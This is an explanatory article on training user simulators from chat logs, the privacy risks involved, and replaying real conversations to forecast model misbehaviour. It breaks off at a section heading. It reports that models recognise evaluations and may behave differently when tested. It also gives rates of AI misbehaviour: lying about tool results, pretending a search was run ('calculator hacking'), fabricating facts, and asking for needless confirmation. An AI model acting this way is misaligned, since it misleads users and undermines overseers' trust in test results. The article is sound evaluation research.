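# Building realistic user simulators from deployment logs without compromising privacy

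## What is a user simulator, and why build one from real conversations?

A user simulator is a language model that plays a human user, such as a customer or a student, in a conversation so that developers can test an AI assistant. Developers can invent the simulated user from scratch or start from deployment logs, which are stored conversations between an assistant and its real users. Logs record how people really write to an assistant, including what they say about their health, debts and quarrels at work.

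### Testing an assistant over several turns

Many tests of language models consist of one question and one answer, but an assistant's ordinary work involves back-and-forth. For example, a traveller who wants to change a flight might give half the booking details, learn that the fare rules forbid the change, and then ask for something else. Each of the traveller's later messages depends on the assistant's replies, so nobody can write the whole script in advance, and a person or a program has to play the traveller while the test runs.

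τ-bench, a set of test tasks for customer-service assistants, works like this. Each task has an instruction describing what the customer wants, a database of orders or bookings, and company policies that the assistant must follow. A language model reads the instruction and plays the customer. The assistant replies and uses tools to look things up or change them, and at the end a program compares the database with the expected result and records a pass or a fail.

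People can play the customer too, but they are slow and expensive, and a simulator can repeat a task as often as the developer likes. However, simulators make unusually easy customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators work through the same 165 τ-bench tasks with the same assistant. When OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's. Only 1.0% of its messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulators also tended to give their name, email address and order number at once, while a person would mention a return and wait for questions. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers and did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. The human figures have a weakness too, because the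 participants were paid to act out a script and had no real problem to solve.

An assistant's measured success also depends on which model plays the customer. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that swapping this model changed the assistant's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Tests with simulated users overestimated the assistant's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. The simulated users were the worst match for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

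The likely cause is how developers train the models that play the user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flipping the Dialogue* that developers train assistants to write complete, well-organised, unambiguous and grammatical text, and that these habits persist when a prompt tells the assistant to act as a user. Real users reveal what they want bit by bit, because typing takes effort, and they often leave without replying once they have their answer. Telling the simulator to behave worse may not be enough to fix this. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings and tested it on 50 tasks, some habits moved closer to the human ones, but the simulator's overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

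### Evaluation awareness

Unrealistic input can also make safety tests less reliable, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only because it takes the situation for a test, a clean result is poor evidence of how it will behave after release.

Most existing tests are easy for a model to recognise. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as real use or evaluation. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations. Its written reasoning was mostly about formatting, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. In most of the real conversations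 it mistook for tests, people were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

Williams and colleagues also had a monitoring model read GPT-5.2's reasoning to see how often it considered, unprompted, that it was being tested. In tests for scheming and for cheating on a task's scoring, GPT-5.2 explicitly considered this in between 1.2% and 26.8% of samples, depending on the group of tests. In real traffic, it did so in 0.018% of conversations, or roughly one in 5,500. These figures count only what the model wrote down, and a model can conclude that it is being tested without writing that. A simulated customer who supplies every detail in flawless paragraphs could well be the same kind of cue as solution.py.

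Realistic input also matters for estimating how often a model will fail in ordinary use. Developers often choose test prompts because they are hard or have caused failures before. This makes sense for finding the worst a model can do, but it gives little idea of how often ordinary users will encounter those failures. Estimating that requires ordinary conversations in their usual proportions, which can be found in the logs.

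### Four ways logs enter an evaluation

Replay uses the real text most directly. A developer takes a prefix, meaning the part of a real conversation up to and including a chosen user message, discards everything after it, and has a new model write the next reply. No user is simulated. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company applies replay to ChatGPT conversations from people who allow their data to be used for model improvement. Software first de-identifies the conversations by removing or masking details that point to a person. The new model then reads the prefix and replies, and another model grades the reply. The conversations stay inside the company, which publishes only rates and statistical comparisons. But replay serves its purpose only if the new model reads the user's own wording.

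A persona is a description of a user (background, goals, manner of writing) that a simulator acts out, and it can be based on logs. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini summarise the task in each of about 1,000 real conversations, such as writing a résumé for an accounts assistant job. A second model turned each summary into a fitting persona, such as an adult with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, and the simulator received both. The summarising model and the researchers, who had picked the conversations by hand, saw the full text. Liu and colleagues could publish everything, including the dialogues, because their source was already public. A company working from private logs could keep the conversations private and release only the descriptions, which are a sentence or two for each user.

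Developers can also train a simulator on the users' messages themselves. Naous and colleagues at Microsoft trained a model to produce the human's next message rather than the assistant's reply. GPT-4o first read each full conversation and wrote an intent, a short statement of what the user wants. The researchers then trained the model on the full user messages. Microsoft released the model, called UserLM, for anyone to download. A trained model can memorise specific passages of its training text and later reproduce them, even though the released file contains only numbers and no readable conversation. UserLM's training text was already public, but a simulator trained on private logs could reveal parts of users' private conversations.

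The remaining use of logs is to generate synthetic conversations. A model reads the logs, or trains on them, and writes similar conversations in which both the user's and the assistant's parts are invented. The company can give these to evaluators who aren't allowed to see the originals, so only the generating model and whoever checks its work need the raw logs. The more closely the synthetic conversations follow the logs, the more they can reveal about real people. Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic, avoids this risk by inventing its scenarios without logs, but those scenarios are then not grounded in real use.

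### WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M

Researchers outside the companies can seldom try any of this on current logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) explain in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that user conversations are private and the companies usually cannot share them, even with safety organisations. Outsiders therefore rely on public collections, and two recur throughout this research. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered *WildChat* by offering free access to OpenAI's models through a public web page. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected *LMSYS-Chat-1M* from a free site where visitors could chat with a range of models or compare two side by side.

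| | WildChat | LMSYS-Chat-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,039,785 | 1,000,000 |
| Distinct IP addresses | 204,736 | 210,479 |
| Period | 9 April 2023 to 1 May 2024 | April to August 2023 |
| Assistants | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 25 models, most often Vicuna, an open model |
| Consent | An agreement screen, then a pop-up about publication | Acceptance of the site's terms of use |
| Removed | Names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and web links | Conversations containing personal details, on a best-effort basis |
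| Metadata left in | Time, country, state, hashed IP address, browser version and languages | Model name, language, moderation results, a flag for redaction |

The WildChat total is for the public release; Zhao and colleagues give a total of 1,009,245 elsewhere. Neither site required an account, so the number of IP addresses (the numerical addresses of internet connections) is only a rough estimate of the number of users.

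The WildChat team asked more clearly for consent and kept more data about each person. The dataset includes hashed IP addresses. A hash doesn't show the address, but the same address always produces the same hash, so it can link conversations that one person held weeks apart. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers could link conversations this way, but maintain that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation back to an individual. Naous and colleagues used the hashes, together with country, to tell WildChat's users apart and keep each person's conversations in the same portion of their data. The fields that Zheng and colleagues list for LMSYS-Chat-1M include no address, location or time, which makes such linking much harder. But its conversation text is raw wherever the filter for personal details found nothing.

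Both collections are imperfect stand-ins for private logs because their users lean towards enthusiasts. Zheng and colleagues describe their visitors as mostly hobbyists and researchers curious about the latest models, and *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) treats the conversations as evaluation sessions in which people probe and compare models. This makes them less suitable for anyone who wants input that does not look like a test. WildChat's page was on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and links to it circulated on Reddit. Its anonymity probably attracted people who did not want their conversations tied to a registered account, and automatic filters flagged more than 10% of user messages as toxic. The conversations are also old, dating from 2023 and early 2024, before assistants did much long work with tools. About two thirds of the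 WildChat sample that Sheahan and Carroll drew had no more than two user messages.

### An invented user

A fictional school nurse lives on an island of 2,000 people, with one school and one nurse. Over one spring, she has three conversations with an assistant. In March, she asks about her epilepsy medicine in two hurried messages without capitals. The ferry has not sailed, her tablets are on the mainland until Thursday, and she wants to know whether she can halve the doses she has left. In April, she asks what to bring to an employment tribunal, where she is challenging the school's refusal to change her hours after a seizure. In May, she wants help writing to the head teacher to ask for later starts, and she pastes in a draft that mentions her job and the island.

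She would be a useful test case for an evaluator. A good assistant has to notice that she can't follow the standard advice to see a pharmacist today, because she has no boat. It should also ask whether she will be alone with children while she is short of medicine. A simulator told to play "a patient with a question about tablets" probably wouldn't mention the ferry, and a human tester might not think of it either.

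She never gives her name, phone number or email address, so software that searches for those has nothing to remove. The March conversation could fit many people on many islands, but the letter could fit only her. Anybody who lives there would recognize her at once, and a stranger would need little more than the school's staff page. Linking a supposedly anonymous record to a particular person is called re-identification. Once an account number or a hashed address joins the letter to the other two conversations, the reader also learns about the seizure, the shortage of tablets and the legal dispute. A persona such as "school nurse on a small island, has epilepsy, is taking her employer to a tribunal" would have the same effect without quoting her. Changing that to "health worker in a rural area" makes her much harder to find, but it also removes the ferry, the reason the standard advice fails.

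## How is a simulator trained on logs, and does it behave more like real users?

A simulator trained on many thousands of messages written by users learns how people phrase requests, what they leave out and when they stop replying. Microsoft's UserLM is trained this way, and several later simulators follow its method.

### Training UserLM

Naous and colleagues started with the 478,498 English conversations in WildChat. Many were near-copies, because people had pasted in the same prompt template with small changes. One template appeared in 81,196 conversations. The researchers counted repeated seven-word sequences in the opening messages, checked the most common ones by hand and removed the near-duplicates, which left 384,336 conversations.

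They then divided these conversations into training, tuning and test sets, using hashed IP addresses to keep each person's conversations in one set. A random split would have put some people's conversations in both the training and test sets, and the model might then have scored well only because it had already learned those people's habits. The training set had 343,951 conversations. They used the hashes only to make the split, and the training text does not include them.

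GPT-4o was instructed to leave specific details out of the intents it wrote. In one example from its prompt, a user asks whether a named antihistamine causes weight gain, and then how much weight they could lose by cutting out sugar for 40 days. The matching intent mentions only strategies for losing weight and the effect of certain drugs on weight. Early trials had shown that the simulator couldn't be steered towards a chosen task without an intent, but that it just repeated the details if the intent was fully detailed.

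Each conversation with K user messages then became K+1 training samples. In K of them, the model received the intent and the conversation so far and had to produce the user's next message. In the last one, it received the whole conversation and had to produce a special marker meaning the user had left. The training conversations yielded 1,047,930 samples, about three per conversation.

The fictional nurse's March conversation has two messages from her, so it would give three samples. GPT-4o might write the intent as "get advice about running short of a prescription medicine". In the first sample, the model has to produce her opening message, in lower case, about the ferry and the tablets on the mainland, from the intent alone. In the second, it is given that message and the assistant's reply and has to produce her question about halving the doses. In the third, it has to produce the end marker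 after the assistant's second reply. The intent leaves out the ferry, the island and her epilepsy, but the model still trains on her own words. Her April and May conversations would go into the same set as March's if she used the same connection each time. If she wrote one of them at school, the sorting would treat her as two people.

In the last step, Naous and colleagues fine-tuned, or further trained, a base version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. A base model has learned to continue text but has not yet been trained to be a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning took 227 hours on four graphics processors. When the researchers started from the assistant version instead, the simulator behaved less like real users on most measures.

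### How closely the messages resemble people's

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that people wrote. It is calculated from the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) in that text, using the formula exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(token | everything before it)), where N is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 7 means that the model's uncertainty was about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens each time.

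Naous and colleagues measured this on PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations. Given the intent, UserLM-8b had a perplexity of 7.4. The smaller of the two Llama assistants told to act as users had 20.8, and the larger did worse, at 36.3. USP, an earlier simulator that Wang and colleagues trained on about 95,000 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, had 30.2. Because each prediction starts from a real conversation, perplexity doesn't show whether a conversation still looks real after the simulator has steered it for five turns.

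Other tests looked at the text the simulators produced:

| Measure | UserLM-8b | USP-8b | GPT-4o told to act as a user | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-text detector's confidence that a person wrote the message (0–100) | 80.2 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 90.2 |
| Match with real endings (F1, 0–100) | 63.5 | 21.3 | 1.4 | – |
| Variety of words across opening messages (0–100) | 94.6 | 94.4 | 74.4 | 94.0 |
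| Overlap between messages and intent | 2.7% | 6.3% | 7.7% | 1.7% |
| Stays in the user's role | 94% | 98% | 39% | – |

F1 combines the share of a simulator's predicted endings that are right with the share of real endings it predicts. GPT-4o scored close to zero because it rarely ended the conversation. In the test of staying in role, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer. GPT-4o was playing the user who had asked the question, but in about 61% of cases it gave an answer, as an assistant would.

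The detector scores are the most striking, especially since GPT-4o's prompt included instructions to make occasional typos and avoid long messages. But detectors mostly learn to recognise assistants' style, and a simulator can avoid that style without writing like a typical user. For example, USP scores almost as well as UserLM on the detector but far worse on endings. The detector was also applied only to opening messages of 50 to 200 tokens, which are longer than many real ones.

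### Comparing whole groups of users

A simulator can write believable messages even if its simulated users are unrealistic as a group, for instance because all of them are patient. Liu and colleagues checked for this by comparing how often each kind of behaviour occurred in real and simulated conversations. UserLM came closest to real users on most measures. Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, compared with 90 for UserLM and 2,102 for GPT-5.2 with a persona fitted to the task. UserLM was also far closer to real users in how often it gave praise, complaints or no feedback.

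Liu and colleagues also compared how often users disclosed personal facts, such as their age, illnesses, relationships and plans. On their distance score, where 0 is a perfect match, UserLM scored 22.7. GPT-4o-mini scored 49.6 when told only that it was a human user, and 77.7 with a fitted persona, which made it talk about itself much more than people do. A simulator with the nurse's full persona would probably bring up her epilepsy and her tribunal in all three conversations, whereas she mentions each only where it matters. UserLM sometimes disclosed too little. In conversations about job applications, it left out the clients and colleagues whom real applicants mention.

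Simulated users' apparent knowledge also matched that of real users less closely on general health than on job applications. This weakness matters because people increasingly use consumer chatbots to assess their symptoms (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026, *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence*).

A larger comparison is less favourable to UserLM. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 simulators on 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing tasks from WildChat. A language model described the user's behaviour in each conversation, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to replies. The researchers converted these descriptions into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and grouped them into 500 clusters. A cluster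 with many real users and no simulated ones shows behaviour the simulator misses, while a cluster with many simulated users and no real ones shows behaviour that real users don't exhibit. To check the clusters, 15 people tried to pick out which of three descriptions came from a different cluster, and they were right 86.7% of the time.

The gap between the two populations is 0 if they are distributed across the clusters in the same way. Two groups of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. UserLM-8b differed from real users by 0.349 on coding and 0.411 on writing. Its writing result was the best of all 24, but on coding, GPT-5.4 with an ordinary prompt did better, at 0.248, as did several other general-purpose models. Naous and colleagues concluded in 2025 that better assistants make worse simulators, but the newest models don't consistently follow that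 pattern.

Even UserLM's good results may be inflated. Both groups of researchers point out that some of the test conversations may have been in its training set, since it trained on WildChat and both comparisons drew on WildChat. The results also depend on what is compared. When Mehri and colleagues clustered the raw conversations instead of the descriptions, every simulator looked close to real users, because the simulated and real conversations shared topics and vocabulary.

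### Adding profiles, commands and hidden reactions

UserLM imitates users in general. A developer can specify what it should ask for, but not what kind of user it should imitate. USP adds a user profile, which a model extracts from each conversation before training. The simulator then learns to write what the user with that profile wrote.

CUE (Calibrated User Embeddings) stores the user as an embedding instead. Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, trained one model to turn a person's session into an embedding and another to turn the embedding into written commands about behaviour and style. The nurse's commands might be to write short messages in lower case and to mention a practical obstacle at once. Any language model can follow such commands, so the developer can switch to a newer one without retraining. The researchers produced the training commands by having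 a language model compare each person's messages with what four simulators would have written at the same point, and with other people's sessions. Another model generates new embeddings, so the developer isn't limited to users in the logs.

CUE's training also pushes the embedding to capture manner rather than subject matter. A session's embedding should hardly change when the researchers replace the words that carry its content. Kantharuban and Mueller acknowledge that this reduces traces of the task but cannot guarantee their removal.

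*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trained simulators to write a hidden assessment before each message, to capture what users think but seldom type. The assessment contains a first-person thought about the assistant's last reply, a rating from 1 to 5, a note on whether the assistant followed instructions, and the user's reaction. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro generated synthetic assessments for the training data from WildChat conversations. It classed users' reactions as criticism in 14.2% of cases, praise in 1.3% and neutral in the rest. By this measure, real users are far less cheerful than the simulated users in most tests.

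Training with the hidden assessments made the 12-billion-parameter simulator's text statistically more like people's. It scored 0.86 out of 1, compared with 0.77 for the same model trained without them and 0.51 for a prompted assistant. The assessments did not improve the 27-billion-parameter simulator's text. The researchers left out every conversation that a moderation filter had flagged as toxic, which is reasonable for training a polite assistant, but a safety evaluator would want some of those users included.

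### Labels taken from the end of a conversation

When a model extracts a user profile or summary from a finished conversation, it describes behaviour that was partly a response to the old assistant. A user who looks "easily frustrated" in the logs may just have received bad answers. A simulator trained on that label will produce angry messages even when a new assistant answers perfectly. Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) call this look-ahead bias in *Controllable User Simulation* and work out its size.

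Their simplest example is a shop assistant that recommends one of two items. Customers buy item A in 80% of the conversations where the assistant recommends it, and item B in 20% of the conversations where it recommends B. The old assistant recommended each item half the time, so half of all conversations ended in a purchase. A developer labels each logged conversation "bought" or "left" and trains a simulator that takes the label as input. The new assistant always recommends A. Real customers would now buy 80% of the time, but simulated customers still buy 50% of the time and don't show the improvement, because half of them are still given the "bought" label, as in the old logs.

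In general, each turn contributes a factor equal to the probability of the label just before the assistant's reply divided by its probability just after. In the shop, this is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. If the reply has no bearing on the label, the factor is 1 and has no effect. Otherwise, the factors multiply from turn to turn. Tennenholtz and colleagues also prove that the results become more erratic as conversations get longer. The mismatch between the old and new assistants adds variance at every turn. If it always adds at least η, the total variance after T turns is at least (1+η)^T − 1, even if the simulator writes perfectly.

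They propose three remedies. A developer can use only traits fixed before the conversation began, such as low patience. A model can label the user's mood, mental effort and current aim at each turn, based on what has happened so far. Or the simulator can receive the new assistant's instructions, so that it learns how users respond to different assistants.

Testing these remedies requires data from people who have talked to more than one assistant. Tennenholtz and colleagues extended ConvApparel, a dataset of conversations with shopping assistants, with conversations from people looking for footwear. The assistants had different characters, from an academic expert to a curt "efficient matchmaker". The researchers trained simulators on conversations with nine assistants and ran them against four unfamiliar ones. Real people had also talked to those four, so the researchers could compare the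 simulators' predictions with what people did. This comparison, called a counterfactual test, is close to what a developer needs before releasing a new model.

With the curt matchmaker, people wrote 11.7 words per message, and 11.9% of their messages were negative. The standard simulator, trained on labels from whole conversations, wrote 25.4 words per message and was negative 26.8% of the time. The corrected simulator, which had turn-by-turn labels and the assistant's instructions, wrote 11.8 words per message and was negative 12.2% of the time. In conversations of six or more turns, the standard simulator's total word count varied about seven times as much as people's, while the corrected simulator's varied almost exactly as much as people's.

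The results on WildChat are more mixed, because turn-by-turn labels seem to correct the length of conversations better than their content. Real conversations lasted 4.3 turns, compared with 7.4 for the standard simulator and 4.8 for the simulator with labels. However, 48.4% of real users refined their request step by step, and the labels raised the simulated share only from 28.7% to 30.2%. Even with the labels, simulated users wrote highly detailed requests almost twice as often as real users did.

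UserLM's intents carry some of the same risk because GPT-4o wrote them after reading each full conversation. If the old assistant had suggested that the nurse call a pharmacy, the intent might include finding a pharmacy's number, even though she hadn't thought of that at the start. Keeping the intent vague reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it.

### Does the assistant succeed as often as it does with people?

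Naous and colleagues at Microsoft also had simulators bring 65 maths and programming problems to a GPT-4o assistant, ten times each. The assistant solved 74.6% of the problems when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower figure more realistic.

UserLM may behave more like real users, but the fall in the assistant's score doesn't prove it. A simulator that typed random letters would bring the score down to zero. No people tried these problems with the assistant, so there is no human score to compare with. The score fell from 70% to 63% in programming, but from 85% to 46% in maths. Every piece of information in the maths problems was necessary for the answer, and UserLM passed on only 76.5% of the pieces, compared with 97.1% for GPT-4o, so some of the problems were impossible to solve as the assistant received them. A person who needed the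 answer would probably have supplied the missing number once the result looked wrong.

The researchers' settings also made the simulator harder to deal with. UserLM's raw output was not good enough for the experiment, so they blocked certain opening words, threw out verbatim repetitions and switched off the end marker. They discarded every message of more than 25 words, because longer ones tended to give away the whole problem at once. Most of the messages that did so well with the AI detector were longer than this, so the detector's result is weak evidence about the ones that lowered the assistant's score.

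A better check is to compare the assistant's results with simulated users against its results with people on the same tasks. Kantharuban and Mueller did this with 483 sessions in which people brought airline and retail problems to an assistant running on GPT-5.2. The assistant succeeded in 61% of them. When USP re-enacted the same customers, the assistant's success rate differed by 54 percentage points, so it must have been about 7%. With UserLM, it differed by 39 points. The share of failures that were the customer's fault was also off, by 73 points for USP and 54 for UserLM. Neither simulator was trained mainly on customer service, so this is a severe test for them. Still, it shows that a detector can mistake a simulator for a human even when the assistant fails far more often with the simulator than with real people.

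An ordinary model given the task description and no persona did surprisingly well. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between the assistant's success rate with simulated customers playing new users and its success rate with humans.

| Model playing the customer | No persona | CUE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 | 32 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 9 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 21 | 12 |

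CUE did clearly better than the plain model with Gemini, roughly the same with GPT-5.4 Mini and worse with Llama, although its simulated customers behaved more like people on most measures of style. Making a simulated customer more human can make them more or less cooperative, which changes how hard the task is. Kantharuban and Mueller conclude that evaluators should check outcomes directly rather than infer them from how natural the messages look.

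A similar check on less scripted work uses SimulatorArena, a set of 909 conversations in which people worked with an assistant on maths or on writing a document and then rated it. Naous and colleagues at Google had their simulators rate the same conversations turn by turn and compared each conversation's average with the person's rating. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation, the 12-billion-parameter simulator with hidden assessments reached 0.40, compared with 0.30 for a prompted model of the same size. With 27 billion parameters, the figures were 0.38 and 0.34. Training improved the correlation at both sizes, but 0.4 is too weak for a developer to infer whether a particular user was satisfied.

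In CUE, documents produced by simulated writers differed in quality from their human counterparts' by 2.2 to 3.6 points on a ten-point scale, depending on the model used as the simulator. Documents produced by two people given the same task differed by 0.9 to 1.5 points.

### Assistants trained against simulators

Developers also use simulators to train assistants. Practising with a realistic simulator should make an assistant better at helping people, so the trained assistant's performance is another way to judge the simulator. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of one small assistant that differed only in the simulator they practised with. One simulator was a model told to play a user. Another was the same model fine-tuned on WildChat users' messages, much as in UserLM. Two other models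 scored each practice conversation, and training rewarded the assistant for high scores.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a story or a personal statement. Each person worked with two assistants side by side for at least five turns and picked the better reply each time. People preferred the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator to the untrained assistant in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the assistant trained with the role-playing model in 57.3%. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing model to the untrained one in only 50.6%, so training with that model made no measurable difference to their choices.

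Its practice scores had not shown this, since both trained assistants scored about 88 out of 100 with the role-playing simulator. With the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant trained on role-play dropped to 72.9, while the other scored 82.5. The first had apparently learned to please one predictable simulator. On a benchmark made from WildChat conversations, opening with a real user's message or adding personas made role-play more useful for training, but it remained less useful than the fine-tuned simulator. A larger role-playing model brought no significant gain, whereas a larger fine-tuned simulator produced a better assistant.

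This is the best evidence so far that training on logs captures something real about users, because the people in the study had no connection with WildChat. But the effect is moderate, and the assistant had only 3 billion parameters. On the WildChat benchmark, the advantage was largest in creative writing and disappeared in maths and coding. Naous and colleagues at Google found the same order in a similar experiment with an even smaller assistant, but the simulators differed by only one or two points.

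Privacy also limited the evidence. Suh and colleagues kept to writing tasks partly because open-ended tasks, such as rewriting a private email, would have involved participants' personal information. The nurse's letter to her head teacher is the kind of conversation they avoided, so the study can't show whether a fine-tuned simulator would help an assistant handle it.

### Personal details in the training data

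Every design here trains on the full text of users' messages. They differ in what else they need:

| Design | Needed besides the messages | Can be left out |
|---|---|---|
| UserLM | A vague intent, and a way to group each user's conversations | Persona, demographic details, and the hashed IP address once the data are split |
| USP | A profile of each user | Any link between one user's conversations |
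| CUE | Commands about style and behaviour, and example messages while the simulator runs | Much of the subject matter, from the embedding only |
| Hidden assessments | Guesses at the user's thoughts, reactions and ratings at every turn | The thoughts, if ratings are enough |
| Controllable simulation | Traits fixed beforehand, or guesses at mood, effort and aim at every turn | Labels based on how the conversation ended |

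The hashed IP address is the easiest field to remove. A company could instead assign each user a random number, split the data by user, and delete the numbers before training. If the data weren't grouped by user, nobody could tell whether the simulator had learned about users in general or about particular people.

CUE's example messages are harder to do without. Each time the simulator runs, it retrieves eight examples from similar training sessions and adds them to the prompt. This did no harm because the training data were public. With private logs, the nurse's message about the ferry could appear in the prompt for another simulated patient, and if an outside company ran the model, that company would receive the message too. Kantharuban and Mueller did not test the commands without the examples, so it is unclear how much realism the simulator would lose.

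Hidden assessments create personal information that was never in the logs. A model might write that the nurse felt ignored when the assistant told her to see a pharmacist, and a reader of the training data could mistake this guess for something she said. A developer who only wants the simulator to criticise at the right moments can train it on the ratings without the thoughts. In the Google experiments, the simulator trained on ratings alone was the best at timing its criticism, although its text was the least like people's.

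None of these choices changes the messages themselves. In their ethics statement, Naous and colleagues at Microsoft warn that UserLM may produce toxic language and that detectors struggle to recognise its text as artificial. They do not discuss whether it could reproduce passages from its training conversations.

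## Can real conversations be replayed instead of simulated?

With replay, real users have already written every user message, so a developer doesn't have to train a simulator or worry about how well it imitates people. OpenAI calls its version Deployment Simulation. In June 2026, it published forecasts made this way alongside the rates it later measured in real use.

### The five steps

OpenAI starts by picking user messages at random from recent conversations with its current model and keeping the prefix that ends with each one. Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so common and rare requests appear in roughly their real proportions. A prefix from the nurse's March conversation could be just her opening message about the ferry and the tablets, or it could also include the old assistant's reply and her question about halving the doses.

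In the second step, the candidate model (the one awaiting release) writes the next reply in a setup as close to the live service as OpenAI can make it. When given the nurse's longer prefix, which includes a reply it didn't write, the candidate has to advise her on halving the doses.

In the third step, an automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. In the fourth, OpenAI adds any discoveries to its list, fixes the grading instructions and has another model label every reply. This produces the forecast. If 20 replies in 100,000 contain hateful text, OpenAI expects the same rate after release.

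In the fifth step, once people are using the new model, OpenAI runs the same graders on their conversations. It checks whether its list missed anything important, whether each misbehaviour rose or fell as forecast, and how close the forecast rates were to the actual ones. If a developer changes its methods in the meantime, it can become impossible to do this check fairly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), this happened with the company's forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its replay software too much since making them.

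### How accurate were the forecasts?

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All involved the Thinking versions, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The graders looked for 20 misbehaviours. Eleven concern harmful content, such as hate, help with violent crime or encouragement of emotional dependence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work that isn't done.

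Two simpler methods served as baselines for replay. The first, Challenging Prompts, is a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the harmful-content categories, and OpenAI already relies on it for launch decisions. The second assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one.

Replay did best at predicting the direction of large changes. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Its one mistake was on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 replies. Three of the six mistakes with Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. None of the models failed on those prompts, so the results could not show any change. For smaller changes, replay was right in 8 of 14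 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9 of 14, so neither did much better than chance.

Forecasting the exact rate is harder. Williams and colleagues express the error as a factor, max(forecast/actual, actual/forecast). If the actual rate is 10, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both wrong by a factor of 1.5. This was also the median error across the forecasts, according to OpenAI, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 include some of the best and worst:

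| Misbehaviour (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was almost exact, although the rate had tripled since GPT-5.2. Calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search, was 21 times more common than forecast. Using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only about three.

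Over all 20 categories, replay was not significantly better than assuming that nothing would change. It was more accurate in 11 of them, but the test of its average score gave p = 0.66. The score measures how improbable each forecast made the observed number of failures, so common misbehaviours carry the most weight. Replay's poor forecast for fabricated facts cancelled out its gain in forecasting lies about tools.

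Many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rate was often a good prediction of the new one. Replay came closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues reasonably stress the large changes, which matter most for a release decision. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change a lot, and so can't trust replay only for those.

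Some of the GPT-5.4 predictions were also made after the model's release. Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026, before release. They then made the replay software more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, when the model was already in use. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day. After that, they found and corrected two mistakes that had both favoured replay. With the corrections, replay still beat Challenging Prompts on exact rates in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but they no longer treat this as a confirmatory result.

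The evidence that replay can reveal new kinds of misbehaviour comes from a single case. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers later found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed it before release. When they audited real conversations with GPT-5.4, they found nothing new. This is good evidence that no new misbehaviour occurs in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, but only if the audit always catches anything that occurs ten or more times in the sample.

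### Environment error and prefix error

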